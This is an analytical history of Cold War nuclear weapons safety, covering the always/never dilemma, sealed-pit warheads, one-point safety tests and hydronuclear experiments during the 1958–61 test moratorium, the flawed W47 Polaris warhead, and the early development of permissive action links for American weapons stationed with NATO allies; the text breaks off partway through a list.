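# What the Cold War nuclear weapons safety record shows about rivalry and dangerous technology

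## How rivalry could make a dangerous technology safer or more dangerous

Nuclear weapons safety, in its broad sense, is the work of keeping a country's own weapons from exploding by accident, falling into the wrong hands or firing without a lawful order. During their Cold War rivalry, from the late 1940s to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and kept many of them ready to fire within minutes. There is no known evidence that any of them produced a nuclear explosion by accident, or that anyone fired one without authority. However, Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American weapons between 1950 and 1980, two of which scattered nuclear material over a wide area.

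Plummer and Greenwood worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including the safety devices. Much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from Sandia, which has its own reputation to protect. Engineers there came to use the word "surety" for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, along with confidence that the weapons will work when properly ordered.

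### Always and never

American leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work on the president's command and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary on this history, takes its title from these two demands, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between them the always/never dilemma. According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), "always" meant that commanders had to be able to strike an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sagan, who documented many failures, thought political leaders had asked the military for the impossible.

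Securing a weapon against unauthorized use can also make it harder to use when the president orders it. For many years the Navy wanted its shipboard weapons to have a removable component, about the size of a plug, which the local commander would hold until the decision to fire. A saboteur couldn't use a weapon without the component, but neither could the president until somebody put it back. For missiles aboard submarines, this arrangement reduced readiness too much, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents. Almost any lock has the same drawback to some degree, so officials must judge how much readiness to give up for security. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, believed that control of the most destructive forces leaned "much more strongly toward always", meaning toward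 ensuring that the weapons would work when ordered (quoted in Burr's 2014 introduction to the Sandia film for the Archive).

### Four dangers

"Never" covers several different events. One is an accidental detonation, a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, set off by a crash, a fire, a lightning strike or a faulty part.

Scattering plutonium is a lesser disaster than an accidental nuclear explosion, but it has many of the same causes. The ordinary high explosive inside the warhead goes off without causing a nuclear explosion, and the blast turns the plutonium into a fine dust that can cause cancer in people who breathe it. Two bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, drew public attention to this danger, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who spent three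 decades in the field.

Unauthorized use means that someone who can get at a weapon, such as a crew member, an allied pilot or a thief, fires it without orders. Engineers set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental detonation, but Stevens thought that no meaningful number could describe the chance of unauthorized use, because it depends on who is trying and how.

The remaining danger is an authorized launch based on false information. Radars or computers indicate an attack that is not happening, and a national leader with minutes to decide orders a launch. The crews carry out the order, and the warheads work as designed. Locks on warheads cannot prevent this, and the definitions at the front of Stevens's history do not include a term for it.

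A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse. Soldiers guarding nuclear weapons had procedures for destroying them if enemy troops were about to overrun the site. Setting off the high explosive would keep a usable bomb out of enemy hands, but it could spread plutonium over the surroundings. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear explosives, also worried that one exploding weapon might set off its neighbours, an effect they called "popcorn". They studied it in 1960, and the question was still open in 1975, according to the National Security Archive's account. Similarly, detailed manuals help honest crews avoid mistakes, but Stevens feared that they would teach a dishonest crew member too much about how the weapons worked.

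### What the sealed pit changed

In most Cold War warheads, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or enriched uranium, called the pit. When detonators set off the explosive correctly, the explosion squeezes the pit and starts a runaway chain reaction. Arming is the series of steps that allows electrical power to reach those detonators. In a bomb waiting to be dropped, a row of switches and similar parts blocks the current. After release, they close one after another until the bomb needs only the fuze's signal to detonate.

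Early weapons also had a much simpler safeguard. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb late, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Without the capsule, the bomb was a large conventional explosive with a little natural uranium in it. A bomber carrying a bomb in this state crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, and a nuclear explosion was not possible. Plummer and Greenwood call separation "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety" because there was no nuclear weapon to detonate until assembly. Stevens likewise describes this control as absolute and later controls as only probable. He allows an exception for deliberate misconduct, but even then the culprits would have needed to get the capsule from an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that held it.

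In the mid-1950s designers began to replace weapons whose nuclear material had to be inserted before use with sealed-pit warheads, which leave the factory with the material already inside the explosive. The two Sandia histories stress different reasons for the change. Stevens says the main attraction was that the new design used scarce nuclear material much more efficiently. Plummer and Greenwood point to the fear of a surprise Soviet attack, which would leave crews no time to assemble a weapon. Both reasons probably mattered. A detail in Stevens supports the second one. The batteries in early bombs held a useful charge for less than a month, and the armed services had accepted that as long as they expected a long warning before any attack.

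A set of probabilities replaced the absolute safeguard. Among them was the later one-point standard, which allowed at most one chance in a million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT if the explosive went off at a single point. Safety now depended on the design of the explosive and the pit, and on the switches. Plummer and Greenwood note that accidents often resemble delivery. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much of what a deliberately dropped bomb does, so a switch that closes when it senses a fall will close in either case. Sealing the pit also meant that plutonium was present in accidents that could not have scattered any if the capsule had been stored elsewhere.

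Some of the 32 American accidents, like the one near Albuquerque, happened to bombs whose cores were still separate, so those accidents did not test the sealed pit.

### The growth of the arsenals

Designers made this change just as the number of weapons took off.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 |

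These totals come from the reference table *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. From 1965 on, its American figures match the official count by NNSA, the US agency that maintains the warheads. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to that count. Between 1955 and 1965, the United States added a net average of almost eight warheads a day.

The Soviet figures in the table are less certain than the American ones, because Moscow released almost nothing about its forces and outsiders have had to estimate them. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, several thousand above what the table implies for 1985. It estimates that from 1945 to 2013 the United States built more than 66,500 warheads and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000.

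Risk depends on how warheads are kept as well as how many there are. A warhead in a guarded bunker runs fewer risks than one on a bomber with its engines warm. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that about two-thirds of America's operational long-range forces were on alert during the Cold War, including nearly all the land-based missiles and about 30 percent of the bombers. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its land-based long-range missiles on alert, but none of its bombers, and it had only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time. The two rivals accepted quite different levels of readiness, so it would be a mistake to assume that rivalry made any particular practice inevitable.

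### Two claims about rivalry

One claim is that rivalry, despite its dangers, leads governments to build safety measures. A government in a serious contest pays for weapons laboratories year after year, and safety engineers can make careers there. Because the contest is urgent, new safety devices enter service with the next weapon. Leaders also have a selfish reason to care about safety, because an accidental explosion in a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

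The Sandia histories give some support to this. Stevens reports that funding for weapons research stayed roughly level in real terms for decades after 1958, so engineers expected to still be there when faults in their earlier work came to light. Plummer and Greenwood report that government overseers pushed strongly for each new weapon to be safer than the one before. When the Cold War ended, the government cancelled the new weapons in full-scale development. The laboratories later dropped a promising idea for a safer explosive because they would not certify so large a change without underground nuclear tests, which the United States had stopped by then.

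This evidence is weaker than it looks. Level funding shows that money was available, but if fear of the Soviet Union drove safety work, one might expect spending to rise and fall with that fear. Stevens also lists among Sandia's guiding principles that a design should get no credit for being safer than the agreed threshold, which fits poorly with the constant improvement that Plummer and Greenwood describe. The end of the rivalry stopped new designs, but it also shrank the American stockpile, which by NNSA's figures fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994. The remaining warheads may have missed out on an improvement, but only about half as many warheads could now have an accident.

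The opposing claim is that rivalry shortens testing, raises readiness and hides faults. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, makes a more general version of this argument in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. It argues that great power competition pushes governments to race for military superiority, suspect their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies, and that each of these may raise the risk of catastrophe. It also says that the size of these effects is very uncertain, as is their direction in some cases.

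There is support for this claim too, some of it from the same people. Stevens writes with pride that Sandia treated delivery dates as absolute requirements and, as far as he knew, never missed one. That record is admirable for a supplier, but it raises the question of what happened when doubts about safety arose shortly before a deadline. Stevens also says that the laboratory rewarded people for admitting defects, and that it might recommend standing a weapon down until engineers had fixed it. In the 1980s the Navy overruled safety experts who wanted a new submarine missile warhead to use an explosive less prone to accidental detonation. Burr explains that this explosive was heavier and would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

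But some resistance had little to do with the Soviet Union. Sandia's managers presented a device that would keep a warhead from arming before a real launch, and nicknamed it a "goofproofer". By Stevens's account, Air Force officers replied that they had no goof-off personnel. Wounded pride, tight budgets and quarrels between agencies also occur in organizations with no foreign rival, so delays from those causes should not count as evidence for the second claim.

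If rivalry produces safety, new measures should tend to follow moments of tension, their supporters should win money or authority by pointing to the Soviet threat, and progress should slow when the rivalry eases. If rivalry mainly undermines safety, the documents should show officials fielding weapons with known flaws to keep pace, putting off repairs that would take weapons off alert, or keeping faults from people who could have fixed them. Both can happen in the same case. With the sealed pit, for example, fear of surprise attack helped to remove a simple safeguard, and engineers then spent decades, with Cold War money, building substitutes for it. Any credit rivalry gets for those substitutes should be weighed against its part in making them necessary.

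The same three questions apply to every case:

1. What prompted the safety measure, or the risk? An accident, a Soviet advance and a worried engineer point to different causes.
2. Who resisted or delayed safety, and on what grounds? An objection that a device would slow a launch is evidence about rivalry in a way that an objection to its price may not be.
3. What would probably have happened with less rivalry? "Less" here means a world in which both countries still had nuclear weapons, but fewer of them, built more slowly and held at lower readiness.

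The third question has no certain answer because nobody can rerun the Cold War with less rivalry. Comparisons help a little. If one armed service accepted a lock that another refused, or if American and Soviet commanders handled the same type of weapon differently, then rivalry between the two countries cannot be the whole explanation.

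## One-point safety and the warheads fielded during the 1958–1961 test moratorium

Once designers had sealed the pit inside the explosive, they needed to know what would happen if an accident set the explosive off. A bullet, a fire or a hard landing would probably start the detonation at one point. The blast would be lopsided, and designers hoped it would wreck the pit without starting much of a chain reaction. A warhead is one-point safe if this holds wherever the detonation begins.

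The standard limits both the nuclear yield and its probability, and the yield limit came first. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a review written with help from the design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, kept the existing guideline of a yield equivalent to four pounds of high explosive. Stevens dates the numerical limits on probability to 1967 and 1968, when the Pentagon official Carl Walske set them out in a letter. So during the moratorium designers aimed for practically no nuclear yield in an accident, but they probably did not yet have to show odds of a million to one.

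### Why boosted warheads were harder to make safe

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb called the primary explodes first, and its energy sets off a second stage. The earliest primaries were much like ordinary fission bombs. They used nuclear material inefficiently, and the weapons built around them were so large and heavy that bombers of the day struggled to carry them and they were poorly suited to missiles. In 1955 the United States first tested a "boosted" primary, which contains small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. As the primary explodes, these fuse and release many neutrons, which split much more of the plutonium or uranium. This allowed a smaller, lighter primary to set off the second stage.

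According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a short history written at Los Alamos, boosting made the old mechanical safeguards much harder to use and in some cases impossible. Extra safety hardware also added back some of the size and weight that boosting had saved. Designers therefore tried to shape the fully assembled warhead so that a one-point detonation would be harmless.

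The laboratories could not reliably predict the result of a one-point detonation with the computers and physical models of the 1950s, so they had to set one off in a nuclear test. A safe design gave almost no nuclear yield, while an unsafe one might give a yield equal to tons of high explosive. Los Alamos conducted 29 tests of boosted designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, and more than a third of them were safety tests.

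Meanwhile, the United States based the payload limits for its small ballistic missiles of the 1960s largely on the expected weight of warheads with the new boosted primaries. If one of these warheads turned out to be unsafe, the services could not simply put an older, heavier one on the same missile.

### The doubts of 1959

President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests on October 31, 1958. In September and October, the laboratories ran a last series in Nevada, devoted almost entirely to one-point safety. Some designs that had already performed well at full yield seemed to be safe and others did not, and nobody yet understood why. The government still produced and deployed some of the designs that had apparently passed. The Soviet Union joined the moratorium after two more tests in November.

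With no new tests to prepare, the designers at Los Alamos re-examined the puzzling data. In June 1959 two of them, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported a result they considered serious enough for a separate memorandum. A warhead's behaviour seemed to depend critically on which point of the explosive detonated first. A test that started the detonation at one point and produced no nuclear yield was therefore little evidence that the other points were safe. Osborne and Sayer warned that if they were right, several systems "now in stockpile or about to go into stockpile" might not be one-point safe.

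Four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 were now in doubt. The military immediately halted production in some cases and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. Thorn and Westervelt do not name the weapons, but *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), written at Livermore, describes how the government in effect grounded the B28, a hydrogen bomb that was just reaching the bomber force. Production and deliveries slowed drastically, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, put its missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension.

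The military gave up readiness while relations with the Soviet Union were tense because two designers doubted a calculation, although the always/never dilemma might lead one to expect a different reaction. In its review two years later, Sandia Corporation disputed that safety always reduces readiness and suggested that a safer weapon might make it possible to maintain a higher state of readiness. The B28 is a good example, since the Strategic Air Command needed the bomb to be safe for it to be usable.

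Los Alamos could redesign the doubtful warheads or add mechanical devices to block a chain reaction. Redesigning them seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. The laboratory thought adding the devices was very undesirable and, for some important weapons, not feasible.

### Thirty-five small experiments

The laboratory responded with "hydronuclear" experiments. Scientists took high explosive, usually arranged as in a real warhead, and put in far less plutonium or enriched uranium than a nuclear explosion needs. The first firing used too little for any chain reaction. They repeated the experiment with a little more material each time until their instruments detected the start of a chain reaction, and they stopped before the energy from fission reached an agreed limit. From the way the reaction grew, they could work out how the full warhead would behave if its explosive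 went off at the same point as in the experiments. They needed a separate series for each starting point and each weapon.

Los Alamos proposed the first series on August 26, 1959. Its director, Norris Bradbury, wrote that his people had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood its full implications. In September John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that Eisenhower had decided to go ahead. In December McCone assured the president that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive.

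On December 29, Eisenhower publicly extended the suspension of testing and said that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments". A message dated December 31 told Bradbury that the president had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The government did not announce the experiments, though officials planned to have an announcement ready if needed. Few people outside Los Alamos knew of them until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, described them in a 1976 memoir.

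Scientists fired the first experiment on January 12, 1960, at a remote site at Los Alamos, and eight more by February 11, using the results of each to plan the next. A second series, with a different point of detonation, ended on March 15. They then repeated the process on another weapon from the stockpile. By April 1 they had answered the most urgent questions. They had buried the charges 50 to 100 feet underground, and no experiment had released more nuclear energy than the energy in about a thousandth of a pound of explosive.

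The results confirmed the problem. Luckily, Los Alamos had already tested a safer version of the first weapon at full yield well before the moratorium, so it could refit the stockpiled bombs and change the production line, confident that the new version would work. Thorn and Westervelt do not name this weapon, but their account matches what Miller and colleagues write about the B28.

Another weapon, soon to enter production, did badly in the experiments. Los Alamos learned from them how to make it one-point safe, but nobody had ever tested that version at full yield. The experiments could not show whether it would work, because a boosted primary depends on fusion reactions that begin only after a good deal of fission, and the experiments stopped far short of that. The government delayed the weapon until well after full testing resumed in late 1961, and Los Alamos then needed a long series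 of tests to reach a design that was both safe and powerful enough. Thorn and Westervelt don't name this weapon either. It may have been the B43 bomb, since Miller and colleagues describe a long series of tests to make that bomb safe, but they list it among weapons whose problems came after deployment.

Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments, and Livermore a smaller number in Nevada. Most never reached a self-sustaining chain reaction. The largest energy release, in June 1961, equalled that of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The programme ended when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed full-scale testing on September 1, 1961.

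Miller and colleagues list five more Los Alamos designs, the B43, W44, W50, B57 and W59, that needed nuclear tests after deployment to improve their one-point safety. So for part of the 1960s, the United States had warheads in service that did not fully meet its own safety goal.

The best-known claim about the refit concerns the bomber crash at Palomares in 1966, where the high explosive in a hydrogen bomb detonated and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt write that the refit had cut the risk of a significant nuclear yield there by a factor of more than a thousand, but they show no calculation and don't give the risk before or after the refit. If the refitted bomb only just met the later standard of one in a million, the old version would have had a chance of more than one in a thousand of producing a nuclear yield when its explosive went off at one point.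 That would be alarming for a bomb that crews flew over other countries, but it also means that the old bomb might very well have done no worse at Palomares. The crash therefore does not demonstrate the value of the refit, despite what Thorn and Westervelt suggest, and the experiments themselves are better evidence of it.

### The Polaris warhead

Livermore had a similar problem with the W47, the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, and dealt with it differently. Polaris went from paper studies to deployment in four years, and the submarine George Washington took the first missiles to sea in November 1960, during the moratorium. The warhead weighed about 600 pounds, less than half as much as most others of its time, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing.

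The blog also reports that a one-point safety test of the W47, just before the moratorium, produced a yield of 100 tons, roughly 50,000 times the four-pound limit. Naval Gazing does not cite a document for this figure, so it deserves some caution. But Miller and colleagues confirm that Livermore had not managed to make the W47 inherently one-point safe before testing stopped, and that the moratorium then prevented the tests it needed.

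Livermore added a mechanical safing device instead. Neutron-absorbing material inside the pit would suppress a chain reaction, and a motor withdrew the material when the weapon was armed. The choice was reasonable at the time, since other weapons had used such devices successfully. Miller and colleagues write that the W47's designers were fully confident in theirs.

Sandia Corporation explained in 1961 that if a warhead is one-point safe by design, engineers can prevent a significant nuclear yield by keeping electrical power from arming it. If the warhead relies on such a mechanical device instead, they must also keep the device from moving too early. If it did move early, an accident that set off the explosive at one point could cause a nuclear yield even though nothing had armed the warhead electrically.

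The W47's device failed in the opposite way. Chemical corrosion inside the warhead made it stick when it should have moved. When inspectors sampled the stockpile, the device failed to finish arming in a large number of warheads. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of all W47s would have been duds, and that the number was growing as the warheads aged.

A more specific claim, that most warheads of one W47 version were duds in 1966, is unconfirmed. Miller and colleagues give no year, percentage or breakdown by version, and Naval Gazing says only that the trouble came to light a few years after the stopgap. Miller and colleagues were arguing for more nuclear testing, so they had good reason to cite a dramatic number, although secrecy may have stopped them.

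Engineers could not find a workable way to repair the device, so Livermore replaced the whole primary with one known to be one-point safe and tested the new combination. Naval Gazing places this redesign in the late 1960s. The W47 needed other nuclear tests because its fissile material corroded and a part of the primary proved vulnerable to the effects of a Soviet defensive missile's warhead.

The safing device did make the warhead safer than the bare design by protecting against an accidental nuclear explosion, but it also made the warhead less likely to work when needed. Polaris submarines were one of the most secure parts of the American deterrent, yet they patrolled for years with an unknown share of warheads that would not have exploded, so the weapon was much less useful than the Navy believed.

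### Flaws that only weakened the weapon

Accounts of the moratorium often do not distinguish safety flaws, which can cause an unwanted nuclear explosion, from reliability flaws, which can reduce a weapon's yield or keep it from working. Miller and colleagues list 15 American weapon systems that needed nuclear tests after deployment. They list one-point safety as a problem for seven of these, several of which also had reliability problems.

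The W45, a small Livermore warhead for the Navy's Terrier missile and some Army weapons, had only reliability problems. Livermore developed it partly during the moratorium, and it entered the stockpile in 1962. In a test under aged conditions, the warhead gave half the expected yield. Its radioactive material had decayed at the expected rate, but designers had misjudged how much the decay would affect the explosion. Livermore needed five tests to establish the yield and change the maintenance procedure. The same effect turned up in six Los Alamos designs. Separately, the W45's high explosive changed shape permanently as it aged.

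In 1959, when the W52 warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile was nearly ready for production, two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The type of high explosive used in the W52 turned out to be easier to set off than expected. Los Alamos switched to a less sensitive and somewhat less energetic explosive. Because the moratorium ruled out nuclear tests, the laboratory relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments to make the change. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be of military use. Within three months, the laboratory had a new design and had tested it successfully.

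The moratorium explains why Los Alamos redesigned the W52 without a test, but not why the Army received an untested warhead in April 1962. American testing had resumed in 1961, months before the W52 entered the stockpile, and Los Alamos did not test the new version first because its scientists were so confident in the redesign. This complicates Miller and colleagues' use of the W52 as a striking illustration of what goes wrong without nuclear tests.

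### Whether the weapons could have waited

Thorn and Westervelt concluded from these events that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a pause in testing. They argued that the small experiments could reveal a safety problem but often could not fix it, and that even the successful refit depended on chance, because the safer version happened to have been through a full test already. The moratorium also led many of the testing experts at Los Alamos to move to other work in less than a year, and the laboratory had to assemble a new team.

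Much of this is right. Nobody could prove the repaired version of the second weapon without a full nuclear test. If testing had continued through 1959, Livermore might well have found a safe primary for the W47 and never needed the device that stuck.

However, the one-point flaws were in the designs before the moratorium, and earlier safety tests had missed them by starting the detonation at the wrong points. By Thorn and Westervelt's account, the suspension let designers study the old results more closely, and they found the danger. Without the pause, they might have found it in a later test, or they might have moved on to the next design and left the B28 as it was. Thorn and Westervelt are more believable on this point because it is awkward for an argument against test bans.

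The government also did not have to field new designs at the same pace while it could not test them. Miller and colleagues count seven new designs that entered the stockpile during the moratorium. The government did delay the second weapon that Thorn and Westervelt describe until Los Alamos could test a safe version. It could in principle have delayed the W47 too, since Livermore knew before deployment that the warhead was not safe without its mechanical device.

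Miller and colleagues reject the idea that a weapon can ever be "thoroughly tested". They write that a typical design had fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, because tests were expensive and nobody could try every temperature, age and type of accident. In every case they list, experts believed the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered service, and waiting for complete certainty would have meant never fielding it.

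That is a fair defence of the people who approved the B28, because they had test results that seemed to show it was safe. It works less well for the W47 and the W52. Livermore knew the W47's weakness and relied on a device that had not spent years inside that warhead. The W52 lacked a single test, which Los Alamos was free to run by the time the warhead was deployed.

Holding back the W47, however, would have meant sending Polaris to sea later or redesigning the missile around a heavier warhead. The same design choices that made the W47 light enough for a submarine missile made it hard to keep safe. If American leaders feared a surprise attack on their bombers and land-based missiles, they had good reason to want submarines on patrol in 1960. They may have judged that a flawed warhead was less of a risk than having no Polaris force. Naval Gazing blames the W47's troubles mainly on the "frantic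 rush" to test it before the moratorium and get it into service with Polaris.

The laboratories could not make this decision alone. According to Stevens, their delivery dates came from a schedule based on a stockpile memorandum, which officials prepared every year for the president's personal approval. The government kept setting dates for new warheads after Eisenhower suspended testing. An engineer who wanted to wait for better evidence would have had to challenge those dates.

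The arguments over these events are also political. Thorn and Westervelt's history came out in February 1987, while Congress was considering whether to stop funding nuclear tests above one kiloton. Two months later, Owens (1987) cited it in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, which opposed further limits on testing and was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. Los Alamos and Livermore both depended on testing for much of their work, and their staff were likely to see a ban as a danger. Thorn and Westervelt's dates and technical results are probably sound, but their conclusion that the moratorium was at fault needs more support than they give it.

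Some disagreement came from inside Livermore. In 1987 six members of Congress asked the laboratory to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether past faults showed a need for continued testing. Livermore agreed, and also had Miller and colleagues write their own report. The two reports appeared in the same month and reached opposite conclusions. Kidder's *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) reviewed 14 designs whose problems supporters of testing often cited, and concluded that this history had little if any relevance to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable without tests. His conclusion concerned existing, tested weapons, while the worst problems of 1958 to 1961 involved new designs entering service.

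The moratorium was a small easing of the rivalry, so a world with less rivalry might have had even fewer nuclear tests. But the United States would also have had less reason to field seven new designs in three years, and could have held back the W47 until it had a primary that did not need a motor and a wire to be safe.

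## Permissive action links and the fear of losing control of weapons in Europe

While the weapons laboratories worried about accidental explosions, other officials worried about who could fire the American nuclear weapons in Western Europe. The United States had set many of these weapons aside for allied forces, and by 1960 some were loaded on allied aircraft with allied pilots standing by. The government responded with a coded lock called a permissive action link, or PAL.

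### How the lock works

A PAL is a switch in the electrical circuit that arms a weapon. It stays open, blocking the arming power, until someone enters the right code. It still works if the weapon's guards are overpowered or change sides.

The first PALs were simple electromechanical switches that responded to a coded series of electrical pulses. A crew had to unlock the weapon on the ground with a portable controller and battery, which together weighed about 25 pounds. Sandia's engineers carried this equipment onto airliners as hand luggage to show it to officials in Washington. Later PALs sit deep within the weapon's electronics and shut down after a limited number of wrong codes.

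According to Stevens, engineers at Sandia insisted on keeping PALs separate from the devices that prevent accidents. Both interrupt the arming circuit. A PAL should close soon after a proper order arrives so that the crew is ready to act, but once unlocked it gives no protection in a crash. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. If one switch did both jobs, either the crew would get its weapon ready too late or the weapon would lose its protection against accidents too early.

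Even so, the idea came out of accident prevention. Sandia's "goofproofer" did not work for demolition charges, because soldiers would place them by hand and a sensor would have nothing distinctive to detect. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, designed a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 his colleagues described this work to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. Later that year, Agnew saw how the United States was looking after its weapons in Europe and found another use for the switch.

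### American weapons on allied aircraft

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, NATO leaders agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads in Europe for the allies to use in a war. The United States would keep custody of them, while the allies would provide the storage sites and guard them against outside attack. Custody meant enough American control that nobody could obtain a weapon without "an act of force", according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). NATO's military headquarters did not specify how much force that meant.

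The United States sent the weapons mainly because of the Soviet army, but also to save money. The Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons partly to spend less on troops, and it offered them to NATO partly because the allies had not raised the conventional forces they had promised. The military also wanted a very large stockpile. In June 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended 51,000 to 73,000 warheads by 1968, far more than the country ever had.

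How much control the Americans had over a weapon depended on how quickly it had to be ready. Warheads for the Honest John, a short-range rocket, normally stayed in storage. Even if a commander ordered crews to mount them on the rockets, an American custodian kept a small arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate, until he received and checked the order to fire. The Thor and Jupiter missiles stood ready with their warheads attached, and the Pentagon thought removing a vital part would delay them too much. An allied officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch one, so American custody, in the words of the Pentagon history, "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

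The allied fighter-bombers were the most worrying case. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Lauris Norstad, decided to put allied strike squadrons on quick reaction alert, and the order took effect that July. In each squadron he considered capable, two aircraft were armed with complete nuclear weapons and ready to take off within 15 minutes. An American custodian was supposed to control the weapons until Norstad released them, but the aircraft and pilots belonged to the ally.

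It was doubtful whether putting American bombs on allied aircraft was legal. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American nuclear weapon. It did not use the word "custody", which the executive branch had adopted and defined itself. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the nuclear programme, disagreed with the administration and with each other. Senator Clinton Anderson, the chairman, thought that an American bomb on an allied aircraft was already in joint possession, and that Congress would have to change the law to allow it. Representative Chet Holifield could accept the arrangement while the plane was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". The State and Defense Departments held that it was lawful in both cases, provided that the plane took off only when an enemy attack was imminent.

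The committee also felt that the Pentagon had misled it. In 1958 officials had assured Congress that they would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles. Ramey, a senior member of the committee's staff, complains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the committee was officially told about the two-key system only after it asked. The Defense Department kept the system classified as secret even after newspapers had published photographs of an Air Force major holding his key.

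### The inspection trip of 1960

In November and December 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee to Europe to see for himself, with Agnew as a scientific adviser. Holifield later told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the arrangements technically met the law's requirements for custody, but that for practical purposes the United States had turned the weapons over to friendly countries and kept "just a token custody". He was especially worried about countries with unstable governments or strong Communist parties, where someone might seize the weapons or there might be a "Colonel's Revolt". Agnew suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans.

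The subcommittee's report reached the new president, John F. Kennedy, early in 1961. In it, the subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and recommended PALs for all the weapons in NATO Europe, along with better protection against rifle fire and better communications. At one base the inspectors had found crews depending on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad's headquarters near Paris. The subcommittee added that if the government wanted to keep weapons on allied alert aircraft, it should openly ask Congress to change the law.

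The report did not treat the lock as a substitute for settling who was allowed to possess the weapons, but the lock was much easier to agree on. It required money and engineering, whereas changing the law would have required a public debate about giving American hydrogen bombs to West German or Italian pilots.

### Kennedy stops the deliveries

Four days before he left office, Eisenhower approved the next round of nuclear deployments. In February 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission decided to delay it so that Kennedy could review it. The commission was uneasy about sending more weapons abroad and losing control over them to the military.

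Kennedy's advisers were also reviewing NATO strategy, with the aim of "getting the nuclear genie back in the bottle". In April he approved a policy that called for quickly securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use. It barred local commanders from firing nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the president or someone he had delegated it to. The Joint Chiefs did not readily accept the policy, replying that existing NATO strategy was flexible enough and that nuclear forces had to keep being modernized.

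In May, on the recommendation of Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy allowed deployments for American forces to go ahead but stopped new ones for allied forces. Weapons already with allied units stayed there. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether American control over the weapons "actually conformed to law", and officials wanted PALs to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a "psychotic" from trying to fire one.

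Three committees, each led by a military service or a defence official, studied the locks in 1961. Stevens reports that some of them did not favour any lock because they thought good security was enough. The armed services also disliked the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive". Stevens calls this a subtle but critical reference to the quarrel between civilian and military interests. The new name perhaps made the lock sound more like a way to allow a weapon's use than a set of civilian instructions.

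In March 1962 Gilpatrick told the president that the Pentagon was urgently developing locks for the weapons assigned to allied forces. He also argued that withholding warheads for weapons the United States had promised to support would badly damage the alliance. In April, Kennedy approved new deliveries and told the Atomic Energy Commission to produce PALs as soon as it could. The halt had lasted less than eleven months, and it ended well before most of the weapons had locks.

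### Which weapons to lock

Kennedy then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly the government could lock the weapons and at what cost. Wiesner's reply of May 29, 1962, which is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), distinguished four things that a lock might be for:

- stopping a single "psychotic" individual;
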